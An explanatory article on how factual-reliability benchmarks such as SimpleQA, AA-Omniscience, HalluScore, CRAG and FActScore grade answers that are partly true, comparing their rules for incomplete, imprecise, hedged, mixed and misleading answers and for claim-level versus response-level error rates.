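# Scoring partly true answers when measuring the factual reliability of language models

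## What makes an answer partly true?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer factual questions fluently whether or not the answer is right. To measure how reliable the models are, researchers and companies ask a model many questions, compare its answers with known correct ones, and publish a score. Much of the public discussion of how often models "hallucinate" (roughly, state falsehoods as facts) is based on these scores. Most answers are easy to mark, but some are neither fully right nor fully wrong, and the test's designers must decide how much credit to give them.

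One such test is AA-Omniscience, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis built from 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. One item (a single question in a test) asks for the higher heating value of coal coke, a measure of the heat the fuel gives off when it burns. The question specifies the unit (million Btu per short ton) and one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, illustrate their four grades with four answers to this item. "24.8" is correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain of the exact value" is an abstention, a response that declines to answer. The grader is the person or model that assigns an answer to a category. Here it is another language model, and it grades "25" as partially correct, a category for answers that are "accurate and nearly complete but not at the correct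 level of detail".

The answer 25 is true if we read it as "about 25", since 24.8 rounds to 25, but false if we read it as 25.0. On the first reading, it only lacks a digit that the question asked for.

### Five kinds of partly true answer

Rounding is only one way for an answer to be partly true. The others are easier to see in a question with a longer answer, such as "Who walked on the Moon during the Apollo 11 mission, and in what year?" The reference answer is Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin, in 1969.

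| Kind of answer | Example | False statement in it? | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | "Neil Armstrong, in 1969." | No | One of the two names is missing |
| Less precise than asked | "Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin, in the 1960s." | No | It gives the decade instead of the year |
| Mixed | "Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin, in 1969. They stayed on the surface for three days." | Yes | The main answer is right, but the stay lasted less than a day |
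| Hedged | "Neil Armstrong and either Buzz Aldrin or Michael Collins, in 1969." | No | It offers two candidates and chooses neither |
| Literally true but misleading | "Neil Armstrong, Buzz Aldrin and Michael Collins flew to the Moon on Apollo 11, in 1969." | Not in the words | The reader will conclude that Collins walked on the Moon, when he stayed in orbit |

A partly correct answer is incomplete, imprecise or a mix of true and false claims. Hedged and misleading answers are borderline cases, because there is no sharp line between hedging and abstaining, or between a misleading truth and a falsehood.

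Of the five answers, only the mixed one contains a false sentence. The incomplete, imprecise and hedged answers lack something, but everything in them is true. Even the hedge is true, because if Aldrin walked on the Moon, then either Aldrin or Collins did. *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) describes the difference in terms of logic. Suppose a program has to turn data into sentences, and the data describe a restaurant as Italian and low-priced. The output "x is an Italian restaurant" is too weak, because it follows from the data but does not imply all of them. The output "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" is too strong, because it implies the data but does not follow from them. An output can also be logically independent of the data ("x is a veggie restaurant") or contradict them ("x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant").

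The Apollo examples can be classified the same way, with the reference answer in place of the data. The incomplete, imprecise and hedged answers are too weak, and the mixed answer is too strong. An answer can be too strong without being false. For example, an answer that added that the astronauts left a flag behind would go beyond the reference but still be true. The reference alone can't settle whether an extra detail is true, so somebody has to look it up.

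Scoring rules often treat false information and missing information alike. In the AA-Omniscience grading instructions, 28.1 for a reference answer of 28 (too much detail) falls into the same partial category as 25 for 24.8 (too little), while 1.5 for software version 1.5.0 counts as incorrect, alongside plain errors. *RubberDuckBench* (2026), a test of AI coding assistants, reports separate deductions for invented and missing information, and its graders deduct more for invention. Four models gave the fewest answers with invented content. One of them, Grok 4, also did well overall, but the other three had lower totals because they lost most of their marks for leaving things out. A reader who saw only the totals could easily have thought these three invented the most.

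Partly true answers are common once responses run to more than a few words. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026) contains 4,000 answers in Arabic, and annotators marked where each error occurs. The 1,789 answers with errors contain 2,419 erroneous passages, or about 1.4 each. Most of these passages are short, and many appear in otherwise plausible answers. One error type is the "over-specific addition", a detail more exact than the evidence supports. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) classifies mistakes in answers to scholarly questions. It separates completely incorrect answers from partially incorrect ones and has a subtype for answers that get the broad concepts right but the details wrong.

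Misleading answers are harder to classify. *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) gives an example from a computer-written basketball report: "Marc Gasol scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies. Isaiah Thomas added 15 pts". Thomas did score 15 points, but for the opposing team. A grader who checks each sentence against the match statistics will find no errors, but most readers will wrongly conclude that Thomas played for the Grizzlies. Reiter would count any statement that misleads most readers as a hallucination, even if it is literally true.

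Reiter's standard is attractive from the reader's point of view, but it would make many incomplete answers false. Van Deemter points out that a weather forecast that leaves out a hurricane misinforms its audience, because people infer that no hurricane is coming. Similarly, "Neil Armstrong, in 1969", given as a full answer to the question of who walked on the Moon, suggests that nobody else did. The line between incomplete answers and false ones would then depend on what a reader may reasonably infer, and Van Deemter expects annotators to disagree substantially over such judgements.

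### Partial truth and partial confidence

How true an answer is depends on what it states, not on how confident it sounds, though an unsure answer can loosely be called "half right." The Apollo answer with the three-day stay is only half true, even though it is stated firmly. "I'm not sure, but I think it was Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin, in 1969" is fully true despite the hesitation. A hesitant answer like this one still commits, weakly, to one version of the facts, unlike an answer that hedges between candidates and leaves the facts open.

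Graders do not always distinguish between these. Another example in the AA-Omniscience instructions concerns the philosopher who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment. The reference answer is Carl Ginet. A response that suggests Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet but includes an admission of ignorance counts as not attempted because of that admission, even though it contains the correct name.

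In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that the word hallucination should be reserved for confident errors, because a firmly stated falsehood gives the reader no cue to check it. They call a response confident if it does not openly express uncertainty. Researchers seem to support this distinction more than they apply it. The team audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought that hallucination and uncertainty should be distinguished, but only 4 reported having done so in their own work.

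The proposal by Kim and colleagues accounts for confidence but doesn't resolve how to score partial truth. It treats every response as exactly one of three things: correct, an expression of uncertainty, or a committed error. It has no separate category for a confident answer that is half true, so someone must still decide whether the three-day stay turns a correct answer into an error.

Neither property shows whether a model would give the same answer again. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave a range of models multiple-choice questions and varied only the form of the prompt, for instance by shuffling the options. On Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, overall accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point, but the chosen answer changed with the prompt for more than half of the questions. A model may therefore give a correct answer by chance, or repeat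 a wrong one under every version of the prompt.

### What a test can do with a partly correct answer

Accuracy is the share of all items that a model answers correctly. A hallucination rate measures false output, but its denominator differs from test to test. Jackson and colleagues divide the number of incorrect answers by the number of all answers that are not correct, including abstentions and partial answers. The 44.7% hallucination rate in *HalluTruthQA-4K* is the share of all 4,000 answers that contain a hallucination, so the two rates are not comparable.

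Binary scoring marks every answer right or wrong, so a strict rule counts a partly correct answer as wrong and a lenient rule counts it as right. Graded scoring adds at least one score or category in between. A test designer can also drop partly correct answers from the calculation. For the coal coke item, 25 could therefore score the same as 24.8, the same as 28.0, or somewhere in between, or it could be left out.

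All four are in use, sometimes for the same sort of answer. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) had people check 17 models' answers to 827 questions in Arabic. It used a lenient rule, recording a "partial hallucination" when an answer dealt with the main question but added fabricated facts, while still counting that answer as non-hallucinated. *HalluTruthQA-4K* is stricter and counts a whole answer as hallucinated if it contains a single localised error. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a still stricter rule for a test of legal work, under which a document that meets every requirement earns nothing if it contains one material hallucination. A lenient rule suits someone who wants to know whether the model found the answer, but someone who has to sign the document will probably prefer a strict one.

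The coal coke answer gets its own category, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, still has one for partial answers. They count neither as correct nor as hallucinations. Other designers prefer a weight, or partial credit (*w*), the fraction of full marks that a partly correct answer earns. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, built a grader with different weights for different shortfalls. If the evidence it retrieves is inconclusive, an answer less specific than the reference starts from 0.85 and one that covers only some of the requested items starts from 0.6. An answer that lists several candidates without choosing one starts from 0.25. A false statement about the very thing asked cuts the score to a quarter of what it would have been. The grader thus treats false and missing information separately,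 although an otherwise perfect answer with such an error scores the same as an undecided one. The invented three-day stay might escape the penalty, because the question was about who and when.

Dropping answers that are hard to judge can skew the results, because the dropped answers may differ from the ones that remain. In the same study, two annotators labelled 400 answers as correct or incorrect, and a third settled disagreements. Only 16 answers received neither label, because they were abstentions or impossible to determine, and the comparison of graders used the other 384. But when Feng and colleagues looked at earlier model graders that could reply "cannot judge", they found that between 79% and 89% of the answers that drew this reply were correct.

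### Why several vague claims resist a definition

Each example so far has had a reference answer to compare it with. Van Deemter's analysis also requires one, and it applies in full only when the task is to express all the information in a given input. A summary should follow from its source, but the source need not follow from the summary, because a summary is meant to leave things out. An open question or an essay has no definite input, so the grader must ask whether the text is true of the world and informative enough for its purpose. Van Deemter doubts that anyone can always answer these questions objectively, especially for a political essay.

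Vagueness makes it harder to decide whether a claim is true. It is unclear, for example, whether a temperature above 22 degrees Celsius makes "it's a warm day" true. A hotel description might call the place close to the old town, reasonably priced and popular with families, and none of these claims has a sharp boundary between true and false. Reiter mentions a tourist attraction described as close when it is 10 km away. He also mentions a basketball report that credits a team's "frontcourt", which some readers took to mean two players and others three, so only some of them saw a hallucination. The number of errors in a text can also depend on how the scorer divides it. A patient summary that records both "no family history of bowel issues" and a father with colon cancer must contain an error, but readers cannot tell from the text which statement is false.

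Counting errors would not be enough, and a yes-or-no label does not record their size or the harm they do. Van Deemter notes that a logical test of this kind shows whether a text adds or omits information, but not how much. Reiter adds that a medical summary that wrongly says the patient is vomiting could change the treatment, while one that wrongly says the patient's wife is vomiting probably would not.

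*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) proposes that before calling an output a hallucination, people should specify the reference world (the facts against which to judge the output), the inputs the model could see, and a rule for what prevails when they conflict. This would clear up disputes in which two graders rely on different sources. It helps less with the hotel example, where both graders may use the same map and still disagree about what counts as "close".

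Short-answer tests avoid most of these difficulties through how they word their questions. Jackson and colleagues include only questions with a single correct answer, such as a name, a date or a number, and state the required format in the question. An answer of 25 to the coal coke question is not precise enough because the question asks for one decimal place.

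## How do short-answer tests classify a partly correct answer?

SimpleQA, a short-answer test that OpenAI released in 2024, relies heavily on careful wording to prevent partly correct answers. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) say they told the writers of its 4,326 questions to ask "which city" or "which company" instead of "where", and "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". A second person then answered each question without seeing the first answer, and the team kept the question only if the two answers matched. Most of the remaining questions have one answer at one level of detail, but models still give partly correct answers, so the test needs a rule for them.

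### The grades in five tests

In SimpleQA, a language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted by comparing it with the reference answer. An answer is correct if it "fully contains the reference answer without contradicting the reference answer". It is incorrect if it "contradicts the reference answer in any way, even if the contradiction is hedged". It is graded as not attempted if the reference answer is "not fully given" but nothing contradicts it. Read literally, this last definition covers incomplete answers as well as abstentions.

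A year later, Google researchers Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the test to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. They kept the three grades but rewrote parts of the grader's instructions, so several partly correct answers get a different grade.

AA-Omniscience uses four grades, including one for partial answers. Artificial Analysis now runs the test with 3,000 questions, down from 6,000, after removing those that had become too easy. The grading examples below come from the instructions Jackson and colleagues published with the first version.

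The labels in HalluScore, the Arabic test, record whether the model made something up, not whether it answered correctly. Alansari and Luqman define a hallucination as an unsupported statement about the real world and call any other wrong output an error. Human annotators label an answer a factual hallucination if it contradicts verified knowledge, a faithfulness hallucination if it misinterprets the question, and "no hallucination" otherwise. The last label covers correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers that the model gave with visible doubt, so a model that hallucinates on 25% of the questions has not necessarily answered the other 75% correctly.

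*CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tests systems that search for documents and then answer from them. Human graders give each answer one of four scores: 1 for perfect, 0.5 for acceptable, 0 for missing and −1 for incorrect. A partly correct answer graded acceptable therefore earns partial credit of *w* = 0.5. A system's "truthfulness" is its average score over all questions. In the automatic version of the test, language models do the grading, and a single grade, "accurate", replaces perfect and acceptable and scores 1.

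The table applies these rules to three answers to the question "Who walked on the Moon during Apollo 11, and in what year?" None of the instructions covers every case, so some verdicts are inferences from the nearest example. Where a cell has two verdicts, the written rule supports both.

| Test | Incomplete: "Neil Armstrong, in 1969." | Less precise: "Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin, in the 1960s." | Right with a false detail: both names and 1969, plus "They stayed on the surface for three days." |
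|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Incorrect by the grader's examples, not attempted by the published definition | Not attempted or incorrect | Correct |
| SimpleQA Verified | Incorrect | Not attempted or incorrect | Correct |
| AA-Omniscience | Partial or incorrect | Partial | Correct or partial |
| HalluScore | No hallucination | No hallucination | No hallucination, with the false passage recorded |
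| CRAG, human graders | Acceptable (0.5) | Acceptable (0.5) | Acceptable (0.5) |
| CRAG, automatic | Accurate (1) | Accurate (1) | Accurate (1) |

Both versions of SimpleQA give the best grade to the only one of the three answers that contains a false statement, and they count the two entirely true answers as errors or abstentions.

### When part of the answer is missing

SimpleQA's published definitions and its grading instructions classify incomplete answers differently. Under the definitions, "Neil Armstrong, in 1969" counts as not attempted because it contradicts nothing in the reference answer. But the grader uses a longer set of instructions with examples. One example is a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, for which the reference answer is Malia and Sasha. The instructions list "Malia." as incorrect, and an answer that names Malia but expresses uncertainty about the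 other child as not attempted.

Both answers name only Malia. They are probably graded differently because "Malia." on its own suggests that Obama has only one child, while the longer answer makes clear that a name is missing. In effect, SimpleQA counts an omission as an error, or as an abstention if the answer acknowledges it. The instructions don't explain this distinction. Their stated reason for all the incorrect examples is that a statement in the answer contradicts the reference, but "Malia." does so only if the grader reads it as a complete list. Haas and colleagues kept both examples.

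An answer is still correct if it leaves out details in the reference that the question didn't ask for. For example, if the question asks which city OpenAI has its headquarters in, "San Francisco" is correct even though the reference adds "California". Jackson and colleagues copied these allowances into AA-Omniscience.

It's unclear whether "Neil Armstrong, in 1969" would earn the partial grade, which requires an answer to be "nearly complete", because it gives only one of two names. The instructions describe the version number 1.5 as "correct but incomplete" and still mark it as incorrect, which suggests that it would not. But that example falls under a special rule that version numbers and other identifiers must match exactly, so it doesn't settle the question for names. The problem should rarely arise in AA-Omniscience, since its questions ask for a single short answer.

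Partly correct answers arise more often in CRAG, where 403 of the 4,409 questions ask for a set of things, such as the continents in the southern hemisphere. An answer that lists all but one of them is still informative, so the instructions to the human graders class "accurate but not complete" answers as acceptable. The instructions set no limit on how much may be missing, so an answer with one item out of five could get the same half mark as an answer with four.

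HalluScore has no rule about omissions. An incomplete answer contains no invented information, so the annotators have no grounds for calling it a hallucination, and it gets the same label as a complete one.

### When the answer is not precise enough

SimpleQA's graders must check numbers to the last significant figure of the reference. If the reference for a paper's citation count is 120k, then 115k and 124k are correct because both round to 120k, and 113k is incorrect. The answer "100k" is also incorrect, but adding "around" changes the grade to "not attempted", because SimpleQA treats "around 100k" as neither confirming nor contradicting the reference.

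"In the 1960s" looks most like another of the examples, "more than 50k", which is true but vague and counts as not attempted. But Wei and colleagues treated similar answers as wrong when they checked their own data. They had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions and confirmed that 41 of the answers were incorrect. Seven of those were incomplete, for instance giving only the year when the question asked for the month and year.

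For SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues replaced the rule about significant figures with an acceptable range for each numeric question. Small counts and other inherently exact quantities, which made up 44% of the numeric answers they classified, still require an exact match. Most other numbers get a margin of about 1%, and very large ones about 5%. For example, the reference answer for the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 is 8,282, and a model answered 8,333. The old grader marked this incorrect, but the new one marks it correct because it accepts anything between 8,199 and 8,365.

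The new rule therefore allows more than rounding, since 8,333 is a false figure given to full precision. A rounded answer such as "about 8,300" would have been true, though less precise than the reference. Accepting a near miss is reasonable for an estimate of a large quantity but has little to do with whether the statement is true. On the same 1,073 questions, the change raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the test's main measure, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on the attempted ones.

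The two rules also give different grades to the coal coke answer, 25 for a reference of 24.8, which AA-Omniscience grades as partial. Under SimpleQA's original instructions, it is incorrect because it does not match the reference to the last significant figure. Under the revised instructions, it would be correct because a 1% margin would run from about 24.55 to 25.05.

### When a right answer comes with a false detail

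Both versions of SimpleQA distinguish between a false addition to the answer and a false statement made alongside it. "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is incorrect because Susan is an extra name in the list the question asked for. By the same logic, an answer that said Armstrong, Aldrin and Collins walked on the Moon would be incorrect. The claim about a three-day stay is different because it doesn't contradict the reference answer, which gives only two names and a year.

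The original instructions left some doubt about this. They permitted hedging and guessing only if the response "contains no incorrect information", a condition that a strict grader might have applied to every answer. Haas and colleagues removed the doubt by stating that "Only the direct answer matters" and telling the grader to ignore anything else unless it contradicts the reference.

They told the grader to ignore additional information because this makes its verdicts more consistent. To find the weak points of the old instructions, they collected answers from several models, had the grader mark each answer ten times with high randomness, and read the answers whose grades varied most. Correct answers with additional information were one recurring source of disagreement. One question asked who governed Assam in the spring of 1949, and the model correctly named Sri Prakasa but added the dates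 of his whole term. Under the new instruction, a false detail in such an addition doesn't lower the score, although a user who reads the whole answer will still see it.

AA-Omniscience mostly avoids the problem by instructing models to reply with "JUST the answer". When a model adds something anyway, the grading rules conflict. One example counts an acronym followed by its expansion as correct because the answer contains everything the question required. But under another rule, an answer with more detail than the reference is partially correct, such as 28.1 when the reference is 28. Neither example includes a false addition, and the grader isn't instructed to look for one.

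HalluScore's lenient rule also requires the annotator to "write the full hallucination span", that is, to copy out the false passage. Because the data include this passage as well as the grade, anyone who prefers a stricter rule can count these answers as hallucinations.

Such answers are rare in this test. Alansari and Luqman report rates between 0.00% and 0.04% for their 17 models. These figures are almost certainly fractions rather than percentages, because 0.04% of 827 answers is less than one answer, so the highest rate would be about 4%. The prompt asked for brief answers without details, which must have kept the rates low. OpenAI's o3 averaged five words per answer and had a rate of 0.00, while Claude Opus 4 averaged about 25 words and had a rate of 0.03.

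Human graders in CRAG have to judge how serious the false detail is. An answer with a "major hallucination", such as a wrong date or number, is incorrect. An answer that deals with the question but "might be off on some additional details" is still acceptable. The three-day stay fits both descriptions, because it is a wrong number and an additional detail. As a rule of thumb for such cases, graders are told to consider whether the error could mislead users "on what they were asking". Here the user asked who and when, so the answer would probably be acceptable. If it had given the year as 1968, it would be incorrect and score −1.

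### Hedged and misleading answers

The two versions of SimpleQA differ most clearly on answers that list several candidates without choosing one. The original instructions mark an answer as incorrect when it offers three possible pairs of names for the Obama children. The revised instructions grade a similar answer, "Neil Armstrong and either Buzz Aldrin or Michael Collins, in 1969", as not attempted. A model may now mention several candidates, but it must eventually commit to one, and the grader judges only that one. Haas and colleagues wanted graders to treat lists of guesses consistently, so that a model gains nothing by including the right answer among them.

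AA-Omniscience's only example of a hedge, the "fake barns" answer, includes an admission of ignorance, so it does not show how to grade a hedge without one. HalluScore's annotators label any cautious answer "no hallucination" unless it relies on a phrase such as "many people believe", in which case they label it a factual hallucination. Alansari and Luqman do not explain this exception, but many of their questions concern common misconceptions, which a model could easily pass on using such a phrase. CRAG's instructions do not mention hedging between candidate answers, so the human graders have to decide whether such a response is useful.

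None of the five tests has a category for answers that are literally true but misleading. "Neil Armstrong, Buzz Aldrin and Michael Collins flew to the Moon on Apollo 11, in 1969" could pass as correct in SimpleQA, since it contains both names and the year and doesn't contradict them. But a grader who reads it as a reply to the question will notice the third name and mark it as incorrect, like the answer with Susan. Graders using AA-Omniscience could also mark it either way. Two of the tests have rules that could be applied to such answers. A HalluScore annotator could decide that the model answered a question about who flew instead of who walked, and call this a faithfulness hallucination. CRAG's rule of thumb about misleading users is meant for false details, but a grader could reasonably extend it to a true statement that misleads them.

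### What happens when answers drop out

Some measures leave out partly correct answers. Wei and colleagues report the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, but also "correct given attempted", which is the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones. This second figure excludes every answer that the grader marked as not attempted. Those include most abstentions, but also the answer that names Malia and admits to not knowing her sister.

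The questions that remain then differ from model to model. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions and got 54.1% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 94.6% and got 53.8% of those right. GPT-5 answered 50.9% of all questions correctly and Claude Opus 4 only 19.2%, yet the two look about equally reliable when only attempted questions count. Claude's 54.1% covers only the roughly 355 questions it attempted, which were probably easier for it than the rest. The distortion is small when few answers are excluded, as when Feng and colleagues set aside 16 of 400.

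Designers can also remove questions that invite partial answers. Haas and colleagues dropped or corrected questions when their sources conflicted. They removed 101 questions that had ambiguous wording or more than one possible answer, and another 44 because the sources gave numbers more than 5% apart. This makes the remaining verdicts more trustworthy, but it also leaves the test with fewer facts on which good sources disagree. A careful answer about those facts would often have to be hedged or approximate.

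### Why designers choose different rules

SimpleQA's rule is attractive mainly because it is quick and easy to apply. A model can grade thousands of answers with three labels and no research, because it only has to compare two short texts. Wei and colleagues did not formally study the grader, but they read 100 answers from each of the three grades and disagreed with it only twice. This is a good result, though much of the agreement is due to the type of question. Most answers to a question such as "what year" are plainly right, plainly wrong or missing, so a sample of 300 may contain few hard cases.

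Haas and colleagues went further in the same direction by setting acceptable ranges and telling the grader to ignore extra information, both of which leave the grader fewer decisions. This makes sense if the aim is to compare how many facts different models have stored, because an unreliable grader would add noise to the comparison, and a stray remark about the length of a moonwalk is little evidence of whether the model knew the names.

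AA-Omniscience has a partial grade for a different reason. The test measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted ignorance, and a model that answers 25 when the correct answer is 24.8 has not done that. With only three grades, the designers would have to count the rounded answer as either full knowledge or a hallucination. The fourth grade makes grading harder. Jackson and colleagues compared several models as graders and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because its grades were closest to those of human graders.

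HalluScore's rule suits researchers who study fabrication because it keeps invented facts separate from other failures. The recorded passages can also help train or test programs that detect hallucinations. The rule is less useful to someone choosing a model, because a model that abstained on every question would never hallucinate.

CRAG comes closest to measuring what users care about, since its graders judge whether an answer serves the purpose of the question. Yang and colleagues modelled the questions on what people ask smart assistants, and they penalise invented answers more heavily than missing ones because invented answers damage users' trust. Between 8.8% and 13.3% of the answers from five commercial systems received the middle grade, acceptable but not perfect, when each question counted equally.

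This kind of grading takes a lot of labour. Two people graded each answer and agreed 94% of the time, and a third, more experienced grader settled the remaining cases. Automatic grading takes much less labour, and one of its two grading models matched the human verdicts about 99% of the time, but only after the team had merged the "perfect" and "acceptable" grades. The merger gives full marks to acceptable answers, which otherwise earn half marks. Microsoft's Copilot Pro, for example, gave 62.6% perfect, 11.7% acceptable and 17.9% incorrect answers, for a truthfulness score of 50.6. The same human grades would have produced a score of 56.4 if acceptable answers had earned full marks.

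The organisers of a 2024 competition based on CRAG used automatic grading for the first stage and to select the top teams in the second. Human graders then assessed those teams' answers.

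## How is a long answer with both true and false claims scored?

Most researchers grade each claim in a long answer separately and report the share that are true. A single grade works for a name or a date, but a biography may contain 35 claims, some true and some false. Nearly every biography would fail under a strict rule and pass under a lenient one, so a single grade would reveal little about how reliable the text is.

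### Splitting the answer into claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set out the method that most later tests follow. They asked language models for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages and scored each one as follows:

1. Discard the response if the model declined to answer.
2. Split the text into "atomic facts", short sentences that each contain one piece of information. A language model made the first split and human annotators corrected it.
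3. Check each fact against English Wikipedia and label it supported, not supported or irrelevant to the prompt.
4. Divide the number of supported facts by the number of all facts.

A model's FActScore is the average of these shares over all the biographies it wrote, so a biography with 10 claims counts as much as one with 50.

The Apollo answer with the false detail splits into four claims: Armstrong walked on the Moon, Aldrin did too, it happened in 1969, and they stayed for three days. Three of the four are true, so the answer scores 75%. "Neil Armstrong, in 1969" and the answer that says "in the 1960s" both score 100% because everything in them is true. SimpleQA ranks these answers in the opposite order.

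Min and colleagues chose atomic facts as the unit because whole sentences are often only partly true. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Other researchers had added a "partial support" label for such sentences, but Min and colleagues thought its definition could be subjective and lead to low agreement between annotators. They expected each atomic fact to be clearly supported or unsupported.

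InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 42.5%. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, scored 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% on biographies of the best-known people to 16% on those of the most obscure. Claims near the end of a biography were also less accurate than those near the beginning, a pattern that a short-answer test cannot detect.

An unsupported claim is not necessarily false. For example, PerplexityAI said that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated money to charities, which counted as unsupported because Wikipedia did not mention it. The published figures also imply that irrelevant facts are counted in the score's denominator. PerplexityAI copied a lot of irrelevant text from its search results, and would have scored roughly 85% without those facts.

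### Giving credit for completeness

FActScore measures precision, the share of an answer's claims that are true. It does not measure recall, the share of the relevant facts that the answer includes, so a model can raise its score by writing only what it is sure of. In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind published LongFact, a set of prompts for long answers, and F1@K, a measure that combines precision and recall.

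Recall is hard to measure because nobody can list every fact that an ideal answer should contain. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains the solution, in which the tester chooses K, the number of supported claims that a user would want, and gives no extra recall credit for supported claims beyond K.

- precision = supported claims ÷ all claims
- recall@K = supported claims ÷ K, with a maximum of 1
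- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall@K ÷ (precision + recall@K)

Suppose one answer makes 10 claims, all true, and another makes 50, of which 40 are true. If K is 40, the short answer scores 0.40 and the long one 0.89. If K is 10, the short answer scores 1.00 and the long one still scores 0.89. Which answer scores higher therefore depends on K, which the tester chooses based on how much they think a reader wants to know. One task in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* avoids this problem by requiring the model to include every claim from a given list, so K is the length of the list.

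Most work since then has focused on precision. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) survey the field and call splitting, searching and verifying the dominant approach. They also mention a smaller body of work on recall, some of which weights facts by importance. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the original measure, still treats every fact as equally important.

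Companies use the method too. OpenAI's report on its tests of GPT-5, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), uses prompts from both FActScore and LongFact but gives only the share of false claims. The o3 model lists the relevant claims in each answer, then checks them in batches of ten with a web search and marks each as true, false or unsure. On the biography prompts, the share of false claims was 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, and 5.7% for o3, according to the card's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

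This is a large apparent improvement on 2023, when about 42% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies lacked support. Some of the difference must come from the test, because OpenAI's models could search the web while answering, and the grader could also search the web and ignored irrelevant claims.

### Counting claims or counting answers

Most long answers can contain a false claim even when only a small share of all claims are false. Suppose each answer makes 20 claims, and each claim independently has a 5% chance of being false. The chance that all 20 are true is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so about 64% of answers contain at least one false claim.

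Another chart in OpenAI's GPT-5 card, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, shows both kinds of rate for prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations.

| Model | Claims with a minor or major error | Responses with at least one major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
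| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

When scored by claim, o3 is very slightly more accurate than GPT-4o, but when scored by response, it is slightly less accurate. One likely reason is that o3 makes more claims per response, so each response has more chances to contain an error. Neither gap is large enough to mean much, especially since human checkers agreed with OpenAI's automatic grader on only 75% of claims.

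The values in the two columns are closer than the 20-claim example suggests. If errors were independent and every response had the average number of claims, about 29% of gpt-5-thinking's responses would contain an error. The card reports 4.8%, partly because its response-level figure counts only major errors. Errors probably also cluster, so that a response on an obscure subject has several and most others have none.

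Later cards measure different things under similar names. OpenAI reported both rates again for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. According to the website Aigazine, 0.8% of GPT-5.2's claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its responses contained a major error, compared with 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5. If these figures are right, GPT-5's claim-level rate was about a quarter of the rate in its original card, while its response-level rate was about 50% higher. The prompts, the grader or the model must have changed.

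OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a much larger improvement in accuracy per claim than per response. On conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. If the first figure means 23% fewer errors per claim, about a quarter more claims per response would cancel most of the gain.

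OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published in August, still gave both rates, but its response-level rate counted any factual error, whereas the GPT-5 card had counted only major ones. The text of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published a month later, describes only a response-level rate, which also counts any error, along with a measure of how often the model repeats the specific mistake a user had reported.

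Someone who looks up a single fact in a long answer needs the claim-level rate, because it comes closer to the chance that this fact is wrong. The response-level rate is the one needed by someone who plans to forward the whole answer to a colleague, but it is hard to compare between models unless their answers are about equally long.

### How finely to split

The claim-level rate for the same answer also depends on how the grader divides it into claims. If a grader treats each sentence of the Apollo answer as one claim, one of the two claims is false and the score is 50%. Splitting the first sentence into three claims raises the score to 75%. If the grader also splits the second sentence into two false claims, one about Armstrong's three days and another about Aldrin's, the score drops to 60%.

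*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) compared several methods of splitting text into claims and found that FActScore varies with the method. A higher score didn't necessarily mean the method split the text well, so the study proposes a separate measure of splitting quality called DecompScore. The method it calls WiCE did worst on this measure because it often left several facts in a single claim, although it covered the text well and added little of its own. The study recommends trusting the FActScore from the best splitting method and deleting any extracted claim that the original sentence does not support. Without this check, the model can lose marks for a falsehood that the splitter introduced.

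*DecMetrics* (2025) offers another way to check the splitter. One of its three measures, completeness, recombines the extracted claims and uses a language model to estimate the probability that they support the original text. A splitter that dropped the three-day stay would score low on completeness, even though the answer's FActScore would rise to 100%.

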